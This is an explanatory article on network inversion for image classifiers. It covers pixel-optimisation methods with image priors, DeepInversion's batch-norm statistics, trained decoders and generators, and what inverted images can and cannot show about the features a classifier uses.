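# Interpreting image classifiers by inverting them and extracting features from the inverted images

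## What does it mean to invert a classifier and look for its features?

Network inversion is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a trained neural network produce a chosen output. An image classifier is a network that maps an image to one score per class, so inverting it yields images. The user picks a class, such as "7" or "truck", and the method returns images that the classifier puts in that class. Researchers have used inversion since the 1980s to test, attack and explain networks.

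The explanatory use is the hardest to justify. A trained classifier consists of thousands or millions of unlabeled numbers, and an image that makes it give a known answer seems to offer a way to understand them. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) trained a second network to produce inverted images and recorded the vectors of numbers that these images produced inside the classifier. They then decomposed the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The hope is that these directions correspond to the features the classifier uses. Whether they do depends partly on what "uses" means and partly on some facts about classifiers that are true whether or not they are inverted.

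### The parts of a classifier

An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so a computer stores it as a list x of 784 brightness values. The classifier passes this list through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, does the same with a small set of weights that it reuses at every position in the image. The vector that an image produces at a layer is its activation there, and the vector's entries are the layer's units.

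The penultimate layer comes last before the scores. If h is its activation, a final linear map turns h into the logits, one per class:

z = W·h + b

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) writes the whole classifier as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z is every step up to the logits. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability. Inversion is done after training and does not change the weights.

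### Many images, one output

A classifier gives exactly one output for each image, but many images can share the same label, so inverting it has no single answer. An image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros, and the classifier has only ten labels for them. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) reports tests on images that contain no digit. Its baseline models had an eleventh output meaning "none of these", but no training image had that label. The models never chose it for any image in the MNIST test set or in a collection of non-digits. This is unsurprising, since nothing in training rewarded that output, but it means that the models classified every non-digit in the test as a digit.

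Some of this loss is intended, because people write sevens differently and a working classifier must give every seven the same label.

A toy classifier with three pixels and one logit shows how information is lost. Let the logit be 2·x₁ − x₂. The images (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 9) both give 2, because the third pixel has no weight. The image (2, 2, 5) also gives 2, because 4 − 2 = 2. The images with a logit of 2 form an entire plane.

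Changing only the third pixel, along (0, 0, 1), does not change this classifier's logit. Neither does a change along (1, 2, 0), because brightening the first pixel by one adds 2 to the logit and brightening the second by two subtracts 2. Any combination of these changes also leaves the logit the same, so (2, 2, 5), which is (1, 0, 0) plus one step along (1, 2, 0) and five along (0, 0, 1), has the same logit as (1, 0, 0). The set of all changes that a linear map sends to zero is its null space.

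Even this example shows a problem with reading an explanation off an inverted image. In (2, 2, 5), the brightest pixel is irrelevant, and the second pixel counts against the class even though it is as bright as the first. We can learn these roles only from the weights.

Real classifiers lose information in the same way at many layers. As *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, any weight matrix with more inputs than outputs has a null space, and adding a vector from it to the layer's input doesn't change the layer's output. In a one-layer digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten logits, changes along at least 774 independent directions have no effect on the logits. The non-linear steps lose more information. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns both −1 and −50 into zero, and softmax discards the overall level of the logits,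 so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability.

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, use the null space to invert a classifier. They start from the probabilities they want and take logarithms to get a set of logits. They then work back layer by layer to the pixels. At each layer, they undo the non-linear function, which must be one-to-one, and apply the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. They then add a random vector from the layer's null space. Once they have an image, they run it forwards through the network to check it. They tested digit classifiers with one, two and six layers, which classified 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9% of validation images correctly. The generated images all scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit. Those for the one-layer network bore some resemblance to digits,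 but those for the deeper networks looked random.

Pattichis and colleagues say that the procedure generates every image with the given output. That claim seems too strong, because the procedure fixes the overall level of the logits, although softmax allows any level, and it only approximates the inverse, since an exact one would be numerically unstable. Still, the procedure shows convincingly that a great many images can produce the same output.

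*Inversion for explanation capability of neural networks and query-based learning*, a Texas Tech University thesis, defines inversion as finding the *set* of inputs that produce a specific output. In practice, a method returns only one member or a sample of that set, and which members it returns depends heavily on the method.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as stripes or a wheel. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, which has one axis for each unit in the layer. Projecting an image's activation onto that direction measures how strongly the image shows the feature.

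A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes as a hypothesized mechanism. On this account, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features. Stripes push its activation towards (1, 0), wheels towards (0, 1) and feathers towards (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both stripes and feathers, and the second to both wheels and feathers, so neither unit identifies a single feature by itself. Reading both units together distinguishes each of these features from the others, but an image with moderately strong stripes and wheels also produces (0.7, 0.7). Interpreting that activation as feathers requires assuming that few features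 are present at once. Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption.

Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in image classifiers. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) inverts single channels of convolutional networks. A channel is one detector that the network applies across the whole image. Each channel's inversion retained content from the whole scene, much of it shared with other channels. Adding the inversions together, each with its sign and weight for a given class, canceled the shared content and concentrated the result on the foreground. The information that distinguished the object was therefore in a weighted combination of channels, which is a direction in channel space.

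The classifier's last step also uses directions. The logit for class c is w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is that class's row of the matrix W. A feature in the penultimate layer can therefore change a logit only to the extent that its direction overlaps with one of these rows. If the layer has 512 units and there are ten classes, at least 502 dimensions of activation space have no effect on any logit. A feature whose direction lies within those dimensions can be real and easy to detect without influencing the classifier's answer.

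### Three meanings of "what the model learned"

Suhail and colleagues write that inversion reveals "the features and patterns learned by the networks behind their decision-making processes". Statements like this are common in the literature, and they run together three claims:

- The model does respond this way to this image.
- The image contains features that the model represents.
- Those features decide the model's output on natural images, meaning images from the training or test data.

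A successful inversion establishes only that the model responds this way, which can be checked by running the image through the classifier. Suhail and colleagues trained their generator to an inversion accuracy of over 95%, meaning that the classifier assigned over 95% of the generated images to the intended class. This is good evidence of the response, but it is not evidence for or against the other two claims. The same paper reports that the images resembled nothing in the training data.

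The classifier's response to an inverted image is useful even without knowing which features caused it. If a classifier labels static as a "3", then the strokes of a 3 are not necessary for that label, however accurate the classifier is on real digits. The response alone may be enough for security work. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) uses inversion to make images that a classifier accepts with high confidence, and these counterfeits work regardless of why the classifier accepts them.

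Showing that the model represents a feature requires looking at its activations as well as its outputs, and even then the model may not use that feature to reach its answer. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that, in a classifier trained to withstand small changes designed to fool it, altering an image's brightness shifted the logits. Softmax cancels any shift that all the logits share, so the shared shift carried information about brightness without affecting the probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds something similar in vision-language models, which take both images and text. From a modest number of the top logits, a simple probe could often predict the number or colour of background objects well above chance, although the task did not ask about these properties. The top two logits alone captured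 little of this information. These models are not plain image classifiers, but in both cases information can reach the output without determining the answer.

The claim about natural images is the one most people care about. Faithfulness here means the degree to which features found in inverted images are those that decide the output on natural images. A reasonable argument for expecting a fair amount of faithfulness is that the weights are the same in both cases, so whatever raises the logit for "cow" in an inverted image ought to raise it in a photograph. This is correct for a purely linear classifier; in the toy example, x₁ has a weight of 2 wherever it appears.

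The argument weakens once there are non-linear layers, because the effect of a pixel depends on which units the rest of the image activates. An inverted image may get its score by activating units that hardly any photograph activates. And even if the same features raise the logit in both cases, they may differ in how often they matter. Suppose an inverted "cow" shows horns, patches of hide and grass. All three might raise the logit, but on real photographs the classifier might distinguish cows almost entirely by the grass, or not by the grass at all because most of the other classes come with grass as well.

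Settling this requires an intervention that changes the feature, holds the rest of the computation fixed, and tests whether the classifier's answer on natural images changes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work on vision models that researchers should combine looking at the images that most activate a feature with controlled interventions on it. An inverted image can suggest what to intervene on, but it can't replace the result of the intervention.

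### Where inversion came from

*Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992), a Usenet post with a short history of the subject, traces network inversion to Williams. Back-propagation, the standard training procedure, computes how to change a network's weights to reduce an error. In *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams (1986) observed that essentially the same computation gives the changes to make to the input while the weights stay fixed. Linden and Kindermann (1989) developed this independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They noted that the result is not unique and depends on the starting point, and they listed feature detection among the uses. Their 1990 paper, *Inversion of Neural Networks by Gradient Descent*, applied the method to networks that recognised digits. According to Suhail and colleagues, these networks performed well on digits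 that were not in the training data but often failed to reject random patterns. The likely reason is that training only needs to separate the classes from one another, so many inputs that resemble no digit are still classified as one.

Other researchers made use of the lack of a unique answer. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, calculated one inverse directly and a basis for much of the null space, so that a user could add null-space vectors and pick the inverse that best suited the application. Linden doubted that a direct calculation could work for a many-to-one mapping, and objected that it left out the units' thresholds. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) describes evolutionary methods that find many inverse points at once.

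Saad and Wunsch (2006), in *Neural network explanation using inversion*, wanted explanations in words and numbers. Their algorithm, HYPINV, uses inversion to extract rules in the form of hyperplanes. Under each rule, the network gives a certain output if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The user can demand closer agreement between the rules and the network, but the rules then become more complicated. This is a stricter standard than judging a picture plausible, because agreement with the network can be measured. Saad and Wunsch applied HYPINV to synthetic problems, a real aerospace problem and benchmark sets. For an image of 784 pixels, a single rule would be a list of up to 784 weights, which hardly anyone could read. This is a large part of the reason to describe image classifiers in terms of features.

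## How is an inverted image found by optimising its pixels?

Most inversion methods still rely on Williams's observation that back-propagation can adjust a network's input while the weights stay fixed. The image usually begins as random noise or uniform grey and changes in small steps until the network gives the intended response.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, put the goal in a general form:

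x* = argmin over x of [ ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀) + λ·R(x) ]

Φ(x) is the network's response to the image x, either at the output or at some earlier layer, and Φ₀ is the target response. The loss ℓ measures the distance between the two. R is an image prior, a penalty that is low for images with some property of natural ones, such as smoothness, and λ sets how much the prior counts. The inverted image x* is the one with the lowest total. The search for it goes as follows:

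1. Choose a starting image.
2. Run it through the network and compute the total.
3. Use back-propagation to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the total changes with each pixel.
4. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total stops falling, then check the network's response to the result.

Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and take a few hundred steps, each based on a weighted average of recent gradients. Because the network is non-linear, the total can have many local minima, and which one the search reaches depends on the starting noise.

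The toy classifier from the previous section, with its logit of 2·x₁ − x₂, is simple enough to invert by hand. Suppose the target is 2, the loss is the squared error, and there is no prior. At the starting image (0, 0, 0) the logit is 0, so the gradient is 2·(0 − 2)·(2, −1, 0) = (−8, 4, 0). Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient from the image gives (0.8, −0.4, 0), whose logit is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. The search reaches the target in one step because 0.1 happens to be the ideal step size for this classifier.

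The result meets the target exactly, but its second pixel has a negative brightness, which is impossible in a photograph. Starting from (0, 0, 9) gives (0.8, −0.4, 9). The third pixel has no effect on the logit, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its initial value of 9, which makes it by far the brightest pixel in the image.

### A class score or a full activation

The target can be a score for one class or the full activation of a given image, and these answer different questions.

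In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) inverted a classifier that sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. They looked for the image x that maximised S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², where S_c is the class score (the logit for class c) and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, because the network had learned from images with that average subtracted. A single inverted image often combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

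Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' logits fall. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the last two by 5 raises the first class's probability from 0.67 to above 0.99 without changing its own logit. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better images from logits in *Feature Visualization*, but were less sure why, since softmax might simply be harder to optimise through. The probability is still a common target. For example, *Patch Rebirth* (2025) inverts vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the intended class's probability.

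When the target is a full activation, the researcher runs a photograph through the network, records its activation at some layer, and adjusts the pixels of a noise image to reproduce that activation. This target constrains every unit in the layer. If optimising from different noise images always recovers the photograph closely, the layer has kept nearly all the photograph's information. If the results differ, the differences suggest what the layer has discarded.

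Optimising an image for a class target therefore produces something that raises the class score, while optimising it to match a layer's activations shows what information that layer retains. This information may or may not affect the label. The same procedure can also target a single unit or SAE latent, which is useful for testing features.

### What the priors do

Suppose we add a prior to the toy example, with R equal to the sum of the squared pixel values. The third pixel now shrinks towards zero wherever it starts, which removes the stray 9. The penalty also shrinks the useful pixels, so the search stops short of the target. With λ = 1, the best image is (0.67, −0.33, 0), which has a logit of only 1.67. The second pixel is still negative, which can be prevented by forbidding negative values. With that constraint as the only prior, the search goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0).

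Now suppose that R instead penalises the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The best image becomes (2, 2, 2), which is smooth and has a logit of 2. Its second pixel lowers the logit and its third has no effect, yet both are as bright as the first. The images (0.8, −0.4, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) all have the same logit under the same classifier, so the differences between them come from the priors.

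The priors for real images refine these. A norm penalty keeps pixel values from growing without limit. This matters most when the search maximises a score, because in a network without normalisation layers, a higher-contrast copy of an image can produce a larger response. Mahendran and Vedaldi raise each pixel value to the sixth power instead of squaring it. Doubling a pixel value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty mainly affects extreme values. Later the same year, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) added a hard upper limit on pixel intensity. It also kept the gradual penalty, because with the limit alone, pixels tended to reach the maximum.

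Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses fine noise. In its standard form, a change in brightness from 0 to 10 gets the same penalty whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this left isolated spikes in the image. Squaring the differences gives the single jump a penalty of 100 and the ten steps a total of 10, so the spikes disappear. However, the squared penalty also blurs the sharp edges of real objects.

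Random shifts and rotations can suppress high-frequency patterns without an explicit penalty. Before each step, the method moves, turns or rescales the image slightly, so only patterns that keep their effect under these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps per image, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They report that high-frequency patterns dominate the image without such measures. They don't fully understand why these patterns form, but suspect layers that skip positions or pool several into one, which make the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard arrangement. Shifting the image presumably keeps the checkerboard from landing on the same pixels each time.

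Olah and colleagues place all such methods on a spectrum according to the strength of the prior. With a weak prior, the image mostly reflects what drives the network's response, but it may be an input the network would never receive in use. With a strong prior, the image looks more realistic, but it may include things that appear alongside the cause in photographs. For example, grass behind a cow in an inverted image could come from either the classifier or the prior. No setting of λ removes this ambiguity, but varying λ and checking what stays the same can reduce it.

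### Matching the network's stored statistics

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, found a much stronger prior inside the classifier. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, these layers keep running averages of the means and variances, which stay in the finished network and summarise how strongly training images typically activate each channel.

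The method, DeepInversion, optimises images in batches. To a class loss, a norm penalty and total variation, it adds a further penalty:

R_feature = Σₗ ‖μₗ − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ − vₗ‖

Here μₗ and σ²ₗ are the channel means and variances that the batch of inverted images produces at layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored ones.

Yin and colleagues inverted ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with and without this penalty. ResNet-50 assigned 100% of the images to the intended class in both cases. Four other ImageNet classifiers assigned only 7% to 28% of the images made without the penalty to the intended class, but 80% to 94% of those made with it.

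A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained new networks to imitate the original classifier's outputs, using only inverted images, and then tested them on real photographs. The original classifier was correct 95.4% of the time. A network trained on images optimised with the class loss alone reached 13.6%, barely above chance. Adding the norm penalty and total variation raised this to 30.0%, and also adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%.

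This is good evidence that inverted images can contain features sufficient to classify natural ones, but weaker evidence that the original classifier relies on those features, since the new network may have learned to use others. The size of the improvement also shows that little of the useful content came from the class score. The inverted catamarans had water around them and the volcanoes had forest below them. Water may raise the "catamaran" logit, or it may mainly help bring the channel averages to their stored levels. Because the penalty covers each channel separately, averaged over a batch, a single image can still produce a combination of activations that no photograph does.

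Yin and colleagues noticed that their images had similar colours and simplified backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. They suggest that the classifier may keep only the information it needs to tell classes apart, or that starting every image from the same kind of noise may make the results similar. The plain backgrounds would be informative about the classifier under the first explanation, but an artefact of the starting noise under the second.

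The method is also slow. Making 215,000 images took 2,800 GPU hours, though starting at low resolution cut this to about 260. Each new image needs its own search, which is one reason to train a generator instead. Vision transformers usually have no batch-normalisation layers, so they have no batch-normalisation statistics to match. *Patch Rebirth* uses total variation as its prior.

### What successive layers preserve

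Mahendran and Vedaldi used full activations as targets to see how much of a photograph remains at each layer. Their network closely followed AlexNet, the convolutional classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They inverted the activations of 100 photographs from outside its training set. They measured the error as the distance between the inverted image's activation and the target, divided by the average distance between the activations of two photographs.

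| Layer | Average error | Appearance of the inverted image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | Almost the original photograph |
| Third convolutional | 14.4% | Faithful but fuzzier |
| Fifth convolutional | 25.7% | Recognisable, fuzzier still |
| First fully connected | 18.6% | Similar parts in a different arrangement |
| Logits | 8.5% | A rough composition with some of the same parts |

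The error is lowest at the logits, even though the inverted image there is among the least faithful to the original. The error compares activations, and many different images have nearly the same 1,000 logits. Inverting the last layers' activations for one photograph of a flamingo produced images with several flamingos, or pieces of them, at various positions and sizes. These images had nearly the same activations in those layers as the original.

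The prior strongly influenced these pictures. The researchers chose its weight for each layer partly by eye, using stronger priors for deeper layers. When they made the prior a hundred times weaker, the error at the logits fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

Large green areas, however, appeared in many inversions and persisted as the prior weakened. They also appeared in inversions of ten more photographs with no green in them, and in inversions from a network trained to recognise places. Since the prior treated all colours alike, Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the green came from the network. This evidence is more convincing than a green patch in one image, but it doesn't show how green affects the classification of a photograph.

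In the follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether the remaining error changed the classifier's labels. With a suitable weight on the prior, the classifier in most cases gave over 80% of the inverted images the same label as the original photograph. They also showed pairs of inversions to 13 people and asked which was easier to understand. Some regularisation was always better than none, and a strong prior was best for the deepest layers. However, a prior can make an image easier to understand without making it a better account of the network.

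More recent networks also retain a lot of detail. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) inverted VGG19, a convolutional classifier, and two vision transformers trained without class labels, DINOv2 and CLIP. They added noise to each activation before inverting it. In the lower layers of VGG19, they could still recover the photograph almost perfectly when the correlation between the noisy activation and the original was only 0.3. They found a similar tolerance in the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP. A convincing reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the network would ever produce the target activation from a photograph.

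### Inversion without an image prior

Pattichis and colleagues dispense with image priors and treat inversion as an equation to solve. One of their two methods starts from a random image and computes the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes with each pixel. A root-finding algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, uses the Jacobian to choose both the direction and the length of each step. For the toy classifier, the Jacobian is (2, −1, 0) and the first step from (0, 0, 0) is

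2·(2, −1, 0) / (5 + μ)

where 5 is the Jacobian's squared length and μ is a damping term that shortens the step. With μ = 0, this leads straight to (0.8, −0.4, 0), without the user having to pick a step size of 0.1. A pixel that affects no output still keeps its starting value, just as it does in gradient descent.

This method works for any architecture with usable derivatives. Pattichis and colleagues tried it on two vision transformers, ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base, after fine-tuning them on MNIST digits to validation accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. Within 30 iterations, the search found images with a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for any other. The images looked random, especially those for DINOv3, the more accurate classifier.

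Their other method is the layer-by-layer procedure from the previous section, which applies a pseudo-inverse at each layer and adds a random vector from the null space. In the toy example, the pseudo-inverse turns a logit of 2 into (0.8, −0.4, 0). Adding 0.2 times the null-space vector (1, 2, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), and a different random draw could set the third pixel to anything. The method discards the weakest directions of each weight matrix to keep the inverse stable.

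This procedure applies to fewer networks because it requires one-to-one non-linear functions, such as SELU, which Pattichis and colleagues used in their digit classifiers. It does not yet work with ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so it cannot be used on networks like AlexNet or VGG19.

Only the one-layer classifier gave images that looked at all like digits, and Pattichis and colleagues attribute the randomness of the other images to the greater complexity of the deeper networks. They may be right, but the procedure could produce the same pattern because it adds a random vector at each layer, so the six-layer network receives up to six and the one-layer network only one. The starting point also matters. In earlier work, two of the same researchers began the search from training images, and the results stayed close to the training set. Measuring how much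 of the randomness is due to depth would require comparing the networks with the same total amount of added noise.

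## How does a trained generator produce inverted images, and how much does it add?

A generator is a second network that turns a vector of numbers into an image. It takes a long time to train, but can then produce each inverted image in a single pass, without a separate search over pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search took about 6 seconds per image. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) cut this to about 5 milliseconds.

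The drawback is that the image now depends on the generator's weights as well as the classifier's, so the generator can add content that did not come from the classifier. Some generators, usually called decoders, learn from photographs how to turn an activation back into an image, and the content they add comes mainly from those photographs. A conditioned generator, such as the one Suhail and colleagues trained, is trained without photographs and learns only from the classifier's responses to the images it generates. The content it adds comes mainly from its architecture and losses.

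### Decoders that learn from photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and recorded the activation φ at one layer. They then trained a network f to predict each photograph x from its activation, minimising the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖². The best possible decoder under this loss is

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

which is the average of all natural images with the activation φ₀, weighted by how common each one is. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected pre-image.

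The toy classifier with a logit of 2·x₁ − x₂ illustrates this average. Suppose the only natural images with a logit of 2 are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 9), and they are equally common. Given a logit of 2, the best decoder returns (1, 0, 4.5). The third pixel is the average of 0 and 9, and in a photograph such averaging looks like blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore use the amount of blur as a measure of what the layer has discarded.

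The example also shows the limits of this reading. If (1, 0, 9) were three times as common as (1, 0, 0), the decoder would return (1, 0, 6.75), although the classifier had not changed. The logit doesn't determine the first two pixels, since (2, 2, 5) has the same logit. They come out sharp only because (2, 2, 5) never occurs among the natural images. Sharp details, like blurred ones, can therefore come from the photographs.

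Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer. Images decoded from the convolutional layers looked much like the originals but lacked the finest detail, and the error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even from the logits, the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions of the same layers were sharper but lost both the colours and the positions.

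These results are compatible. Many images with a flamingo in the wrong place have nearly the same logits as the original, so a search over pixels can end at any of them. But across real photographs, the logits correlate with colour and position, and a decoder can learn that correlation.

To see which logits carried this information, Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, and the decoder reproduced each colour from the logits. They then decoded the five largest logits alone, and all the logits except those five. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the many logits outside the top five, which were far too small to decide the label.

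A blurry result could also mean that the decoder is weak. To check this, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks of the same design while letting AlexNet's weights change too. These networks reconstructed images from the deep layers far more accurately. The architecture can evidently produce better images, so the difference in accuracy estimates how much information AlexNet lost by being trained to classify.

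Their clearest evidence of a learned prior comes from inputs with no colour. They computed three hand-designed descriptors of edges and texture from greyscale copies of photographs, and trained decoders to reconstruct the colour originals from them. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but they left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. Because the descriptors contain no colour, the decoders must have added it from associations they had learned.

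Another experiment used artificial activations, with each unit's value drawn independently of the others. The decoders for the fully connected layers turned these activations into somewhat realistic images, so a natural-looking inversion doesn't show that the activation came from a real image.

### Inverting one stage at a time

Training a full decoder for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) trains a small inverse for each stage, which predicts the previous stage's activation, and runs these inverses in a chain back to the pixels. If a model has p parameters in n equal stages, separate decoders need about p·(n + 1)/2 parameters in total, while the chain needs p. With four stages, the separate decoders need about 2.5p.

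They applied the method to four transformers. The most informative comparison was between ViT, a classifier, and DETR, which finds and labels the objects in a scene. Reconstructions from ViT stayed fairly detailed throughout, while those from DETR lost their backgrounds stage by stage and the objects' shapes became more typical. When the researchers recoloured a scene, reconstructions from ViT kept the new colours, but those from DETR's encoder shifted towards the objects' usual colours.

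The usual colours may appear because DETR converts objects to a prototype, or because it drops the colour and the inverse module fills in the most likely one, as the greyscale decoders did. Both explanations imply that DETR keeps the actual colour poorly, but the particular shade in the picture may reflect only the training photographs, not the model.

Reconstructions from DETR's later stages had a higher average pixel error than the dataset's average image, yet they still showed recognisable objects. A decoder trained directly on pixel error would normally do at least as well as the average image, so the chain of modules is not estimating the expected pre-image. Each module restores an activation rather than an image, so errors can build up along the chain, but Rathjens and colleagues argue that this design makes the chain follow the model's computation more closely. They also trained several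 versions of each module and used the extra ones to check that their findings weren't due to chance.

### Generators that sample

An average hides the individual images that went into it. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator that returns one sharp possibility at a time. It receives a photograph's logits z and 120 random numbers, and it learns in competition with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminator's score is

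D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂·z)·Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is a vector of features that the discriminator computes from the image. The term with w₁ measures how natural the image looks, and the term with W₂·z measures how well it fits the logits. The generator learns to produce images with a high score.

Generating new images from the same logits but different random numbers shows which details the logits don't determine. The new images differed mostly in pose, size and position. Many were mirrored left to right but not top to bottom, probably because the classifiers had trained on mirrored photographs. The images varied more for a standard ResNet-152 than for a robust one, which is trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it.

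Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and picked the robust classifier's as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. This generator doesn't use the gradients of the classifier it inverts, so the advantage suggests that robust logits contain more information about the image, not just that a robust classifier is easier to search. The same people preferred reconstructions from the standard ResNet-152 to those from Inception-V3, another standard classifier, 52.7% of the time, which is little evidence of a difference with only 256 judgements.

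Teterwak and colleagues also ran reconstructions of 500 photographs from 50 classes back through the classifiers. When the classifier had labelled the original photograph correctly, the robust classifier gave the reconstruction the same label 54% of the time and the standard classifier did so 49.3% of the time. So about half of these reconstructions look faithful but don't meet the most basic requirement of an inversion, that the classifier give them the same label as the original. Training checks the generator's images only against the discriminator's approximation of the classifier, not against the classifier itself.

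*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a much stronger prior, a diffusion model that can already make realistic pictures. A diffusion model is a generator that turns noise into an image over many small steps. The method keeps this model's weights fixed and trains an additional network to steer it with the classifier's last feature map, the grid of activations just before the classifier averages over positions. The diffusion model also receives a fixed text prompt for a high-quality, professional image. The table shows how often the classifier gave the generated image the same top label as the original, over 10,000 photographs. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional classifier and SwinV2 is a vision transformer.

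| Classifier | Steered by the full feature map | Steered by the averaged feature map |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

Neukirch and colleagues conclude that averaged feature maps are too coarse for studying a model's structure. The low figures in the last column, however, measure a failure of the generator. These classifiers compute their logits from the averaged vector, so it contains everything that determines the label, and a perfect inversion of it would match the label every time. If we had looked only at the pictures, we might have blamed the classifier for losing the information.

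They also showed each set of images to the other classifiers. ResNet-50 agreed with the original label on 77% of the images made from SwinV2's features, but on only 63% of those made from its own. Neukirch and colleagues treat this transfer as a sign of robustness, which is fair for image quality. But the images should also transfer if the diffusion model supplies ordinary, well-formed objects that any good classifier recognises, so the transfer provides little evidence about which features are peculiar to ResNet-50.

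### A generator that learns only from the classifier

Suhail and colleagues avoid a prior learned from photographs by training their generator against the classifier alone. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers and a code for the intended class.
2. Use the generator to turn them into an image.
3. Run the image through the classifier.
4. Compute the losses from the classifier's probabilities and its features in the last fully connected layers.
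5. Back-propagate through the classifier into the generator, and adjust only the generator's weights.

The difficulty is getting the generator to produce more than one image per class. In the simplest design, label conditioning, the generator receives a learned vector for each class and is trained with a cross-entropy loss. It can achieve a low loss by finding one image that the classifier assigns to each class and repeating it, which is called mode collapse. Suhail and Sethi (2025) report this problem in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* and respond by encoding the class in a more complicated way.

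Vector conditioning replaces the label with a softmax of N random numbers, where N is the number of classes. The largest entry marks the intended class. With three classes, draws of 2, 1 and 0 give the code (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), which stands for the first class, as do countless other codes. The generator makes no real progress until it has learned this rule, and the researchers believe this delay leads it to explore a wider range of possible images.

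Matrix conditioning adds a grid of N × N numbers, all zero except for one row and one column of ones. For the second of three classes, the grid is

0 1 0
1 1 1
0 1 0

The full design uses both the vector and the matrix. The generator uses the vector in its early layers, which build up an N × N grid. It then joins the matrix to this grid, and further layers enlarge the result to 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels. Heavy dropout, which switches off random units, adds more variety.

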